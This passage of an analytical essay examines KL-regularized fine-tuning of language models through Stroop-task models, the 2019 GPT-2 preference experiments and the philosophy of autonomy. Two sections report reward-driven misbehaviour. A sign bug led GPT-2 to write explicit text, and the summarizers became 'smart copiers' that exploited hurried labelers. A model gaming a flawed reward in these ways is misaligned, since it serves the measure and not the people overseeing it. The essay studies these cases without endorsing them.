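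Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, began with older research on habits, including an 1892 study by Münsterberg of changes to everyday routines such as opening a door or dipping a pen. In the Stroop task, the habit of reading the word is much stronger than the competing response of naming its ink color. According to *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, people take longer to name red ink when the word is "green" than when it is "house", but a clashing ink color doesn't slow them down when they are reading the word. The effect is large enough to show up in small experiments, such as one in *Interference in the shared-Stroop task* in which twelve people named colors faster when the word matched the ink than when it didn't (t = −7.565, p < 0.001).

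### A charge for leaving the default

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, model a person or animal that moves from one situation, or state, to another by choosing actions. This agent has a default policy, πd, which gives the probability of each action regardless of its current goal. In each state it receives the reward there, minus a charge for departing from the default:

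g(s) = r(s) − λ KL(π || πd)

The number λ plays the part of β. The policy that maximizes the total is

π(a|s) = πd(a|s) exp( v(s_a)/λ ) / Σ πd(a'|s) exp( v(s_a')/λ )

where s_a is the state that action a leads to, v(s_a) is the highest total the agent can expect from there on, and the sum is over all available actions a'. With π0 written for πd, this is the rule by which the tilted optimum chooses each token, and v is the look-ahead value. When a single action ends the task, v is simply the reward, and we have the formula for whole replies.

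Piray and Daw include the charge because it makes planning easier. In a maze, the best turn now depends on the turn you will take at the next junction, which depends on the one after that, so exact planning requires solving all these choices together. With the charge, the value of a state depends on an average over the next actions, weighted by the default policy, instead of on the single best one:

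exp( v(s)/λ ) = exp( r(s)/λ ) Σ πd(a|s) exp( v(s_a)/λ )

This equation is linear in the exponentials, so the agent can solve it for every state at once with matrix algebra. Part of the solution is a map of how close the states are to one another under the default policy. The map doesn't depend on the goals' values, so the agent can reuse it when those values change.

Piray and Daw ran 100 simulations of a seven-level decision tree with random costs, and the model found paths with close to the lowest possible cost. They also simulated an experiment in which rats learned a maze with two rewarding boxes and then received a shock in one of them. On their next run, the rats avoided the path to that box, although they had never followed it to a shock. The model did the same after Piray and Daw changed the box's reward from 5 to −5 without changing the default map. The rewards and the map can change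 separately within one running system because the model stores them in different places.

A default policy that learns from experience can produce habits. In a simulated building with four rooms, an agent practiced 1,000 times reaching a goal in one room. When the goal moved to a different room, the agent still tended to enter the old one.

For the Stroop task, Piray and Daw gave the colour response a default probability of 0.2 and a reward of 2, with λ = 1. The table shows the formula's results for these and some other values when the wrong response earns nothing.

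| Required response | Default probability | Reward | Correct responses | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the word | 0.8 | 2 | 97% | 0.12 |
| Name the ink | 0.2 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Name the ink | 0.2 | 2 | 65% | 0.47 |
| Name the ink | 0.2 | 4 | 93% | 1.27 |

People make far fewer mistakes than the third row suggests. The twelve people in the shared-Stroop experiment were right on 94% of trials, counting both matching and conflicting ones. But the model correctly predicts that naming the ink takes more control than reading the word, and that a higher reward reduces errors. Piray and Daw compare the effect of reward with an experiment by Krebs, Boehler and Woldorff, in which 20 people made fewer Stroop errors when correct answers could earn them money.

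### A network that learns the habit

In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) built an agent that learns its default policy and its control over that policy at the same time. It has two neural networks of the same size that receive the same input. The control network chooses the actions and is trained with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for KL divergence from the default network. The default network learns to imitate the control network, but noise in its connections keeps it from learning anything complicated.

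This design comes from the principle of minimum description length. Under this principle, the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down, counting both the account and the data's departures from it. Here the data are the agent's own behavior, the default network is the short account, and the KL divergence measures the departures. The team has agents compress their behavior because agents that do so learn related tasks faster.

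*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, gives the settings. On each Stroop trial the agent received the word, the ink color and a cue for which one to report, and it earned a reward of 1 for the right answer. There were 15,000 trials, 80% of them word reading, and the coefficient on the KL penalty was 0.1. To measure reaction time, the team showed the agent the same stimulus up to five times and counted the showings until the entropy of its answer fell to 0.5, which, in nats, means a probability of about 80% for one of the two answers.

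The default network learned to respond to the word and ignore both the ink and the cue. The KL divergence was highest, and the agent was slowest, when it had to name the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour.

The divergence follows this pattern because of how often each kind of trial occurred. When the word was RED, "red" was the right answer 90% of the time, because most trials were reading trials and the ink matched the word on half of the others. A default network that looks only at the word and imitates a perfect control network will therefore answer "red" 90% of the time. When "red" is right, a control network that always gives the right answer diverges from this default by log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. When RED is printed in blue and the task is to name the ink, the default gives the right answer only 10% of the time, so the divergence is 2.30 nats. With a coefficient of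 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, well below the reward of 1.

The slow responses are harder to explain. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute them to the penalty, which pulls the control network toward the default's answer, so that it needs more showings to settle on the right one. But at a coefficient of 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of the right answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. The exact optimum would name the right color more than 99.9% of the time and would settle on its answer at the first showing. So the delay must also depend on something outside the formula. Perhaps the network had learned less about this kind of trial, which made up only a tenth of its training.

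The formula does not include time, so we need another assumption to get reaction times from it. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* (Futrell, 2021) supplies one for a model with the same product form. The default in that model is how often the agent takes each action overall, which Futrell describes as a habit. Futrell assumes that an action takes longer the more its probability has to rise above the default, and also takes longer if the final distribution leaves the choice uncertain. Under the first part of this assumption, naming the ink of a conflicting word is slow even for a perfect agent, because of the 2.30 nats.

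People tend to avoid demanding versions of the Stroop task, and so did the agent. Before naming colors, it could choose between an option with conflicting words 90% of the time and one with them 10% of the time, and it preferred the second. If the divergences were the ones calculated above, that choice would reduce the penalty by about 0.18 per trial. Moskovitz and colleagues explain the preference by the penalty. However, in the earlier version's equations for training the agent's choices, the return from a choice includes later rewards but not later penalties. The agent may instead have learned to avoid conflicting words because it made more mistakes on them.

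In another simulation, the agent had to go to one of two places on a grid, and the cue indicated one of them 90% of the time. The complete agent could reach either place. When the team removed the control network, the agent went to the more common place regardless of the cue. People with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in keeping goals in mind, make similar mistakes and often head for familiar destinations. This agent also passes the test of separate change, because its habit remains when the network responsible for following the goal is removed.

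### What the shared formula supports

These models can be used to argue that fine-tuning gives a language model two motivations. The Stroop task is a standard example of inner conflict, and psychologists model people's answers in it as a default multiplied by an exponential of value. The tilted optimum has the same form, so its form doesn't rule out conflict in a language model. The fact that training has combined the two factors into a single distribution doesn't rule it out either, because a person's answers in the Stroop task also have a single distribution.

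That conclusion is modest, because the same formula also describes the cook and her thermometer. Piray and Daw mention a Bayesian interpretation of their model. Futrell presents his model as a theory of the problem speakers solve, and leaves open which mechanism solves it. The evidence that people are in conflict comes from their delays, mistakes and experience of effort, and psychologists knew about the conflict before anyone fitted the formula to it.

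The main objection to the argument is about when the two factors are at work. In linear reinforcement learning, the agent uses its default map and its rewards each time it plans. Designers of language models typically keep an unchanged copy of the base model during training because they need its probabilities to calculate the penalty. The finished model can write replies without that copy. It doesn't need to compute the base model's probabilities, the reward or the KL divergence at run time, although it might still do so inside the network.

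This objection is strong against the comparison with linear reinforcement learning, but it is harder to apply to the two-network agent. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that when the agent acts, the control network's output overwrites the default network's, so the default network serves mainly to regularize training. If the agent had stopped learning, deleting its default network would not change the probabilities of its answers. The agent resembles a fine-tuned language model in this respect, yet Moskovitz and colleagues present it as a model of human control.

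The better conclusion seems to be that the agent reproduces some effects of human conflict without two sides competing when it acts, not that a language model can be in conflict without computing the penalty at run time. Moskovitz and colleagues say that their model, unlike most earlier ones, involves no direct competition, because the control policy always determines the action. They also point out that we could describe the control network as adding to or subtracting from the default's probabilities. That description would leave every action the same, so it can't show that the agent really makes such corrections.

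The default network does matter while the agent is still learning. In one simulation, pressing a lever was rewarded half the time, and then the rewards stopped. The longer the agent had practised beforehand, the longer it kept pressing, and removing the default network weakened this effect. People keep learning throughout their lives, so a habit can keep influencing how they change. When a language model's weights are fixed during use, as they usually are, the KL penalty affects its replies only through the changes training has already made to those weights.

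People also respond to rewards that change during the task, as in the experiment where correct answers could earn money. They seem to weigh the reward against the effort as they go. The reward in the tilted optimum comes from training, so a user who wants a frank critique of her poem can't increase it by offering to pay. She can ask for frankness, but that changes the prompt, which can change both the base model's probabilities and the rewards.

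But people don't choose their λ. Piray and Daw set it to 1 in most of their simulations, and they ask why the brain wouldn't keep it near zero, where planning would be most accurate. One possible answer is that neurons have limited precision, and a small λ requires them to multiply very small numbers by very large ones. Another is that the right setting depends on how reliable the default has been. In either case, something other than the person's own decision sets λ, and we still regard the resulting trade-off between money and effort as hers.

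### Does anyone want to read the word?

The reading habit conflicts with the instruction to name the ink colour, and practice can change the habit's strength without changing the instruction. The habit also leaves a trace in people's errors. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* describes intrusion errors, such as answering "red" when RED is printed in blue. The habit therefore passes the first three tests for two motivations, although passing them doesn't make it a motivation.

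If the impulse to read were a desire, people should try to satisfy it another way when something blocks it, as someone curious about a covered word lifts the cover. In the Stroop task, covering the word would make the ink colour easier to name, and few people would go looking for the word afterwards. They also don't regret saying "blue" when they could have said "red". The impulse leaves a remainder in the form of a delay, but not the regret that Williams had in mind.

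The way such habits form also suggests that they are automatic. In an experiment by MacLeod and Dunbar, people learned arbitrary color names for shapes, so that an irregular pentagon might be called "blue" whatever its actual color. At first, the real colors interfered with naming the shapes more than the shapes interfered with naming the colors. After much practice, the reverse was true. It would be strange to say that practice had made these people want to call a pentagon blue.

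In both models, a habit doesn't need reward once the default has learned it. Piray and Daw's default policy makes an action more likely each time the agent takes it, whether or not it leads to reward, and Moskovitz's default network copies the control network. Habits can still begin with a desire, since the agent repeats rewarded actions.

In one experiment, rats learned that a signal came before a certain food, and separately that pressing a lever produced that food. The signal later made them press the lever more, even when they had eaten their fill. In Piray and Daw's simulation, the signal raises the default probability of the matching outcome from 0.33 to 0.5. When the reward is set to zero, the agent follows its default and still favors that outcome, so it is hard to call this tendency a desire for the food.

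The Stroop task may still involve two motivations, because people also dislike effort. They choose the easier version when they can, and would presumably find other ways to save effort when they can't. Described this way, a person doing the task wants to earn the reward for a correct answer and to save effort, while her reading habit determines where effort is needed. She is like Williams's thirsty man in his comfortable chair. The habit corresponds to the default policy, and the dislike of effort to the penalty for departing from it.

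The corresponding motive in a language model would be to stay close to the base model, whichever replies the base model favors. The tilted optimum behaves as though it had this motive, as when it reduced the penalty in the bridge example by saying "No" more often. But a network could learn to do that without representing the penalty, just as the two-network agent could have learned from its mistakes to avoid conflicting words. Better evidence of the motive would be an internal state that tracks the distance from the base model, together with a tendency to keep that distance small even in situations where training had never rewarded doing so.

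## GPT-2 in 2019: a trade-off coefficient set by the designers

In reward training, designers have to choose the number that converts effort into reward, whereas people in models of the Stroop task don't choose it. OpenAI's 2019 experiment with GPT-2 shows how designers make that choice and what happened when a programming error reversed the reward.

### The tasks and the coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two of their four tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a given style, either cheerfully or with vivid physical detail. The other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. About 5,000 choices by labelers from Scale AI were enough for a style task, and the main summarization models used 60,000. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labelers preferred the trained model's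 text to the base model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

The base model already reflected some of the designers' choices. For the style tasks, the designers first trained GPT-2 further on books. For every task, they also lowered its sampling temperature, to 0.5 for news summaries and 0.7 for the rest, and used the resulting model as the starting point. At a temperature of 0.7, the log odds between any two possible next tokens are 1.43 times what they were, so the designers had strengthened the base term before they set a coefficient.

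For summaries, the designers kept β constant, at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit. They had also rescaled the reward so that its standard deviation over the base model's replies was 1. A gain of one standard deviation in reward therefore offsets 10 nats of KL divergence when β is 0.1, and 33 nats when β is 0.03.

The style tasks worked differently. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the base model, which made them hard to compare. So the team chose the distance, 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text, and let a rule adjust β during training:

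e = ( KL − target ) / target, kept between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β ( 1 + 0.1 e )

If the target is 10 nats and the model is at 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. If the model is at 30, the limit on e caps the rise at 2%, so β takes 35 such steps to double. When the model is below the target, β falls and the model can move further away. The programming library PyTorch implements the same idea in its *AdaptiveKLController*.

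### A budget instead of a price

A designer who sets a target distance is working with a budget. Suppose she wants the highest average reward the model can earn without moving more than K nats from the base model. A Lagrange multiplier can build this limit into the objective, just as one built in the condition that probabilities sum to one:

E[r(x)] − β ( KL(π || π0) − K )

Since βK is a constant, the solution is again a tilted optimum, but β is now an unknown whose value must make the divergence equal K. Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price, meaning the amount by which the best achievable result improves with each extra unit of a scarce resource. Here it is measured in reward per nat of divergence.

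We can check this from the formula. If t is 1/β and m is the average reward at the optimum, the divergence is t·m − log Z. When t increases slightly, log Z increases by m times that amount, which cancels the part of the change in t·m that comes from t. The divergence therefore changes by t times the change in m, so the average reward rises by 1/t, or β, per additional nat of divergence.

In the poem example, where the rewards for praise, a hint and a critique are 0, 1 and 3, different budgets give these results:

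| Budget (nats) | Average reward | Resulting β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 |

Each additional nat adds less reward because the first nats are used for the changes that raise reward most per nat. Giving a critique every time takes just under 3 nats, so raising the KL limit above 3 adds no further reward.

Rescaling the reward has different effects under a fixed β and a fixed KL budget. If the designers double all three rewards and keep β at 1, critiques rise from 42% of replies to 89%. If they had instead set a KL budget of 0.68 nats, doubling the rewards would raise β from 1 to 2 and leave the model unchanged.

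This somewhat weakens the idea that a finished model has its designers' exchange rate. One designer might decide that a nat of divergence from the base model is worth 1 unit of reward. Another might limit the divergence to 0.68 nats without any view on what a nat is worth. With perfect training, both would get the same model.

### Units of reward

Because only the quotient r/β matters, anyone who sets the scale of the reward also sets the exchange rate, whether they mean to or not. One example is InstructGPT, the family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 before ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how labelers wrote example answers and then ranked the models' answers. The researchers set β to 0.02 for every model size, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. When they varied β, 0 and 2 both did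 poorly, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

The designers also shifted the rewards so that the labelers' example answers averaged zero, which doesn't change the optimum. The labelers' comparisons set the scale of the rewards, so a difference of 1 meant that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. At β = 0.02, that difference offsets the penalty for 50 nats of KL divergence.

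So the labelers' consistency affects the exchange rate. If labelers prefer a critique of the poem to praise 95% of the time, the reward difference is about 3. If they are less careful or disagree more, and prefer the critique only 80% of the time, it is 1.4. With β = 1 in both cases, the reward multiplies the odds of a critique by about 20 in the first case and 4 in the second. Ouyang's labelers, who agreed with one another 73% of the time, were unknowingly influencing how far the model moved from its starting point.

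Reward training had made the models worse at some public tests of language ability, so the team added a second term, with a coefficient of 27.8, that raised the probability of text from GPT-3's original training data. Ouyang and colleagues reported that this worked better than raising β. Holding the model closer to its starting point in general was therefore a poor way to preserve particular abilities. With the extra term, the ideal result is no longer exactly the tilted optimum.

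Many current recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek that samples several replies to the same prompt. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains that GRPO then standardizes the rewards within each group. This makes the trade-off between reward and KL penalty depend on the question. Suppose the model answers a question sixteen times and a right answer earns 1. If eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the standardized gap between right and wrong is 2. If only one is right, the gap is 4.1, and the same β makes the penalty about half as strong relative to the reward. If all sixteen are right or all are wrong, the reward has no effect and only the penalty acts. The trade-off also changes as the model improves, so no single number describes it over a whole training run.

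### Recipes since 2022

Published coefficients vary widely. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), on an early assistant from Anthropic, reports using 0.001 after the team tried a range of settings. At that value, a departure of 20 nats lowers the objective by only 0.02, so something else, such as the limit on each training step, must have done much to keep the model from moving further. *ReviewGuard* (2026), on a model that assesses scientific papers, uses 0.1 to balance reward against stable text. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 for arithmetic problems.

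*DeepTool* (2026) includes the penalty in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero. It still limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version, but many small updates could take it far from the base model. In some experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* trains models from scratch, so there is no base model, and penalizes them for moving away from the version that generated the latest replies. Without that penalty, GRPO's errors increased during training when rewards were rare. This kind of penalty prevents sudden changes but doesn't keep the model near any particular starting point.

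Fine-tuning without the penalty can damage useful abilities the model already had. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, became much better at chat but substantially worse at mathematics when trained using GRPO without a KL penalty.

Even a positive coefficient may not do what the designers intend. Training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared ways of doing this in *A Comedy of Estimators*. The simplest estimate, the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, works as intended when programmers include it in the reward. But if they add it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, its average effect on the model is zero, whatever β is, so it doesn't act as a penalty. It still adds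 noise, and several of the team's runs became unstable.

GRPO popularized adding a different estimate to the loss. Shah and colleagues show that this doesn't optimize the intended objective either. For a single-step reply, their formula works out to a penalty on KL(π0 || π), the divergence with the two models swapped. The optimum for that penalty isn't an exponential tilt. In the poem example, with β = 1 and the original rewards, it gives 23% praise, 12% hints and 65% critiques, compared with 29%, 29% and 42% for the tilted optimum. Two teams could therefore report the same coefficient and rewards but be training toward different models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a corrected estimate for DeepSeek's training.

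The designers set the coefficient, but the rate at which reward traded off against divergence also depended on the scale of the reward, the labelers' consistency, the estimate of the divergence and, in some recipes, the difficulty of the question. This weakens any argument that assumes the designers fixed the rate.

### The sign error

Near the end of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug they introduced while reorganizing their code, which flipped the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward negative sentiment while keeping its language natural. Labelers for the cheerfulness task had been instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when continuing innocent passages. OpenAI described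 the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem only after training ended.

Taken literally, the explanation doesn't fit the result. The correct score for a reply is

r(x) − β log( π(x) / π0(x) )

and with both signs flipped it becomes

−r(x) + β log( π(x) / π0(x) )

Averaged over replies, the second score is −E[r(x)] + β KL(π || π0), so training would reward the model for moving away from the base model. The score is highest when all the probability is on a single reply, the one with the best combination of low reward and low probability under the base model. In the poem example at β = 1, the model would always give the hint, which has a modest reward but is fairly unlikely under the base model.

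For real text, the bonus for being unlikely would far outweigh everything else. Replies in the style tasks were 24 tokens long, from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the least likely reply must have a probability below one in 50,257²⁴. Always giving that reply would be a departure of at least 260 nats. At β = 0.1 this would earn a bonus of 26 or more, whereas the rewards of ordinary replies had a standard deviation of 1, so the model would have written nonsense.

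The text the model actually wrote fits a third score, −r(x) − β log( π(x) / π0(x) ), in which the reward is reversed but the penalty still works. The optimum is the base model's probabilities multiplied by exp(−r(x)/β). In the poem example, this optimum gives 88% praise, 12% hints and 0.3% critiques.

Ziegler and colleagues use the word "reward" both for r, the reward model's score, and for the combined score that includes the penalty. Their explanation makes sense if the bug flipped the combined score. That would reverse both the preferences and the penalty, which they say would usually produce incoherent text. If the bug also flipped the penalty inside the combined score, then the penalty changed sign twice and worked normally, while r changed sign once.

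This is a reconstruction, since the paper describes the bug in a paragraph and doesn't show the faulty code. It also doesn't specify whether this run used a fixed β or the rule that adjusts β to reach a target. With a reversed penalty, the rule would have made the problem worse, because each move away from the base model would have raised β and so increased the bonus for moving further.

### Fluent either way

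If the reconstruction is right, the bug reversed one factor and left the other unchanged. The model's behavior split in the same way, since its text stayed grammatical but its content became the opposite of what the labelers wanted. This suggests, but may not establish, that the model passes the test of separate change.

But the bug acted during training, so the comparison is between a model from a normal run and one from a faulty run. The comparison shows only that training has two inputs, as a deliberate change of reward would.

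An observer with both models could at least recover the base model's probabilities, but not with either model alone. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each reply cancels the reward terms and leaves the square of the base model's probability. In the poem example, taking square roots and rescaling gives back exactly 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

The accident is more informative about what the base factor is. The model used its ability to write coherent sentences for cheerful stories in one run and obscene ones in the other, much as an interpreter can work for either side in a lawsuit. This supports regarding the base model's contribution as a skill, or a habit of putting words together in the usual way.

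The penalty should also have kept the text on topic, but the faulty model wrote explicit text whatever came before. The formula suggests that the base model's grammar survived because the penalty for writing ungrammatically is much larger than the penalty for changing the subject. Changing the subject takes a few unlikely words, after which the base model itself tends to continue on the new subject, while writing ungrammatically takes an unlikely word at almost every step. Grammar would therefore survive even if the base model's leanings toward grammar and toward suitable subjects were of exactly the same kind, so the difference need not mean that the first was a skill and the second more like a motive.

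### Both sides of the conflict served OpenAI

In this experiment, both the reward and the KL penalty served the designers' aims. The model wrote strings of repeated words when the team removed the penalty, and nonsense when they replaced it with a bonus for randomness. Keeping the text varied wasn't enough, so the designers needed the base model's particular probabilities. The phrase "two motivations" may mislead here, because it suggests that the reward represents the company's wishes and the base model represents GPT-2's own inclinations.

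The reward also did not fully express what the designers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues called the summarization models "smart copiers". On news articles, the main model copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. The researchers disagreed, and suspected that the labelers, who wanted to work quickly, had checked mainly for copying because copied sentences are usually accurate.

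The finished model therefore resembles an employee whose employer has given her two instructions, one of them through a careless messenger, and a rule for balancing them. She may still have motivations of her own, since a person can adopt her employer's aims, even two that conflict. But the conflict between the two terms is no reason to attribute either one to GPT-2 rather than to OpenAI.

### An imposed rate

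The most obvious reason to deny that the trade-off is GPT-2's own is that its designers imposed it. They chose the coefficient or the KL target, and the model couldn't inspect or revise either. Philosophers have used stories about manipulation to work out when outside influence prevents an attitude from being a person's own.

Alfred Mele describes a thought experiment in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who has worked very hard for years because, on reflection, she values hard work. Beth is equally gifted but has other interests. Their dean wants more publications, so while Beth sleeps he has brainwashers give her values just like Ann's. Beth wakes up as driven as Ann and, on reflection, entirely content. Mele concludes that Ann governs herself in this respect and Beth doesn't, even though they now have the same values, because they acquired those values differently.

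Reward training looks a lot like what happened to Beth, because it adjusted GPT-2's weights directly without giving the model any argument for cheerful prose. But the brainwashers wronged Beth by bypassing her existing capacity to consider the case for harder work and reject it. A small child who picks up her first values from her parents has little such capacity to bypass, and we don't conclude that her values will never be hers. GPT-2 before reward training seems closer to the child than to Beth, since there is little sign that it could assess a value and reject it. If so, Mele's story doesn't apply to GPT-2, though that may only be because it couldn't own values at all.

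Derk Pereboom's argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) has four cases. In each, Professor Plum murders someone after selfish but orderly reasoning. In the first case, neuroscientists control his states from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life and then left him alone. In the third, his household and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible in the later one, so he concludes that if Plum isn't responsible in the first case, he isn't responsible in the fourth.

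A fine-tuned model would fall somewhere around Pereboom's cases of programming and strict training. But the argument can't be used to set the model apart from people, because Pereboom argues that such origins don't differ in the relevant way from ordinary ones. If the argument succeeds, people in a deterministic world also lack the kind of responsibility he is discussing. He is also asking whether Plum deserves blame, which requires more than Plum's attitude being his own. A toddler's timidity is her own even though nobody would blame her for it.

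### Upbringing and endorsement

People don't choose the genes and upbringing that shape their trade-offs either, and Harry Frankfurt gives a reason why this might not matter. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he points out that people have desires about their desires. An addict may hate his craving and wish something else would move him to act, or he may be glad to have the craving. Frankfurt thinks a desire belongs to a person in the important sense when the person identifies with it, and he later added that it doesn't matter how the desire or the identification came about.

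By this standard, a model's balance between reward and familiar text would be its own if the model endorsed it, even though OpenAI chose β. But nothing in the experiment suggests that GPT-2 had any attitude toward its balance. If GPT-2 had desires at all, it would be what Frankfurt calls a "wanton", a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them moves it. His examples include animals and very young children.

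Later models can say that they approve of how they weigh things, but this is weak evidence of endorsement because labelers may have rewarded such replies. People's approval of their upbringing also comes partly from that upbringing, but it usually has effects outside conversation. Someone who disapproves of her own caution, for example, may practice taking small risks, avoid friends who encourage her fears or see a therapist. Evidence that a model's stated approval or disapproval changed what it did elsewhere would be much stronger than the statement alone.

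John Christman requires more than present endorsement. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he proposes asking whether the person resisted the way a desire developed, or would have resisted had she paid attention to the process. She must also be able to reflect on it without being deceived about herself. This handles Beth's case well, since she would presumably have objected before the brainwashing.

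It is unclear how to apply Christman's condition to a language model. If researchers describe the training to the finished model and ask whether it objects, the answer comes from a product of that training. They could instead ask the base model, which existed before the training. But a base model continues text, so it may write an objection after one prompt and a grateful acceptance after another. Unless its answers stayed the same across many ways of asking, there would be no fact about what it would have resisted, and the historical accounts would neither disqualify the trade-off nor vindicate it.

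### Training as the one that weighed

Perhaps the model doesn't make a trade-off, though all these accounts of whose trade-off it is are based on the assumption that it does. While GPT-2 was training, a program outside the network did all the arithmetic of reward and penalty, and the resulting weights made some replies more likely than others. A printed train timetable also reflects a compromise between speed and the number of stops, but the planners made that compromise, and it would be odd to ask whether the timetable agrees with it.

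Similarly, a person who once thought hard about whether to eat meat may now walk past the butcher without weighing the reasons again. We call her policy her own because she did the thinking. In GPT-2's case, the training program did the nearest thing to thinking, and whether that program counts as part of GPT-2 seems to depend mostly on how we use the name.

The best objection to the timetable view is that the model also answers prompts it wasn't trained on. Ouyang's team used about 31,000 different prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, and customers then gave it others. Training settled a balance only for the prompts it used. For any other prompt, something in the network has to determine how far the reply departs from what the earlier model would have written, and no designer calculated that.

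This does show that the network resolves cases that training left open, but not that it does so by weighing. It might estimate how good and how unusual a reply is, and balance the two. Or it might extend a pattern without comparing any advantages, as a child who has heard "walked" and "talked" says "goed". Both could produce sensible answers to unfamiliar questions, so good performance on new prompts doesn't show which one the network is doing.

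### Changing the rate for a reason

A model would show more clearly that it does its own weighing if it changed its trade-off rate when it had a reason to. Suppose it is given evidence that labelers rewarded copied sentences because they were in a hurry. A model that weighs for itself could then give less weight to what earned it reward and rely more on what it learned earlier about how people write. It should do this when the evidence is good, but not when the evidence is plainly bad.

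Such a change would be recognizable because halving β doubles the reward term for every pair of replies. In the poem example, the pull toward a hint over praise would go from 1 to 2, and the pull toward a critique over praise from 3 to 6. If a model only became more willing to give critiques, the 3 might become 6 while the 1 stayed the same, which would be a change in what it favors rather than in the rate. Researchers with the base model could give both models the same prompt, with and without the information about the labelers, and see whether the differences between the two models shrank in proportion across many unrelated tasks.

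Some changes in the rate wouldn't count. The rule that adjusted β to keep the KL divergence near 10 nats changed it thousands of times, but the rule responded only to the measured divergence, and it would have done the same if moving further from the base model had been harmless. The rule was also part of the training program, not the model. A model that lowered its rate whenever a prompt contained a certain word wouldn't qualify either. But if designers had trained a model to respond to reasons, that shouldn't disqualify it, because people also have to learn this, mostly from other people.

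In 2019, GPT-2 could not respond to the discovery that its reward had the wrong sign. The labelers were best placed to notice the error, but they couldn't stop the training. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving them something like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to halt the line.

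## Trained language models: whether they reach the optimum and what they keep of the base

Arguments from the formula apply to a trained network only if training brings it close to the tilted optimum, and with the smallest published KL coefficients it doesn't. Suppose the coefficient β is 0.001, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the base model answers a question correctly one time in a hundred. The optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1000), a number with 435 digits, so a model that still gets the question wrong once in a million attempts is far from that optimum.

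With larger KL coefficients, anyone who has both the base model π0 and the trained model π can check whether training reached the optimum. They sample replies to one prompt and calculate log(π(x)/π0(x)) for each. At the optimum, this value is the same for all replies that earn the same reward, so if it varies a lot among correct answers, training has missed the optimum.

Most of the relevant research is about mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving the same few replies, or just one. Mode collapse can happen because training reached the optimum or because it didn't, and people often discuss the two cases together.

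### Collapse at the optimum

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model would give varied replies if training reached the optimum. If the base model gives two replies the same probability and one earns 0.1 more reward, then at β = 0.001 the optimum makes that reply exp(100), or about 10^43, times as likely as the other. They conclude that under common settings even the optimal model would produce very little variety.

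This seems to contradict proofs that the penalty prevents collapse. Juneja and colleagues argue that their KL penalty and entropy bonus avoid collapse because the optimum gives every possible action some probability, but that probability can be tiny. In the poem example, lowering β to 0.1 leaves praise with a probability of about one in 760 billion, so users would practically never see it.

GX-Chen and colleagues also calculate the coefficient at which two replies become equally likely. In one of their simulations, the reward has two peaks, of 0.75 and 1, and the base model gives the higher peak about a seventh of the probability it gives the lower one. The formula predicts that the preference will switch at β = 0.132. As predicted, the simulated model favored the lower peak at β = 0.15 and the higher one at β = 0.1. So training can follow the formula closely when the problem is small.

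At the optimum, replies with equal rewards have the same relative probabilities as in the base model, whatever the value of β. A small β therefore concentrates the model on the best-rewarded replies but doesn't reduce the variety among them.

### Collapse away from the optimum

GX-Chen's team also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned 0. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model favored.

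The team presents this as an example of behavior that is optimal under the objective, but that can be only part of the explanation. If the base model gave 1 three times as often as 2, the optimal model would too, so a quarter of its answers would still be 2. A run that gives only 1 is close to the optimum only if the base model hardly ever gave 2. Any run that settled on 2 reversed the base model's preference, which training with equal rewards should never do, whatever the KL coefficient.

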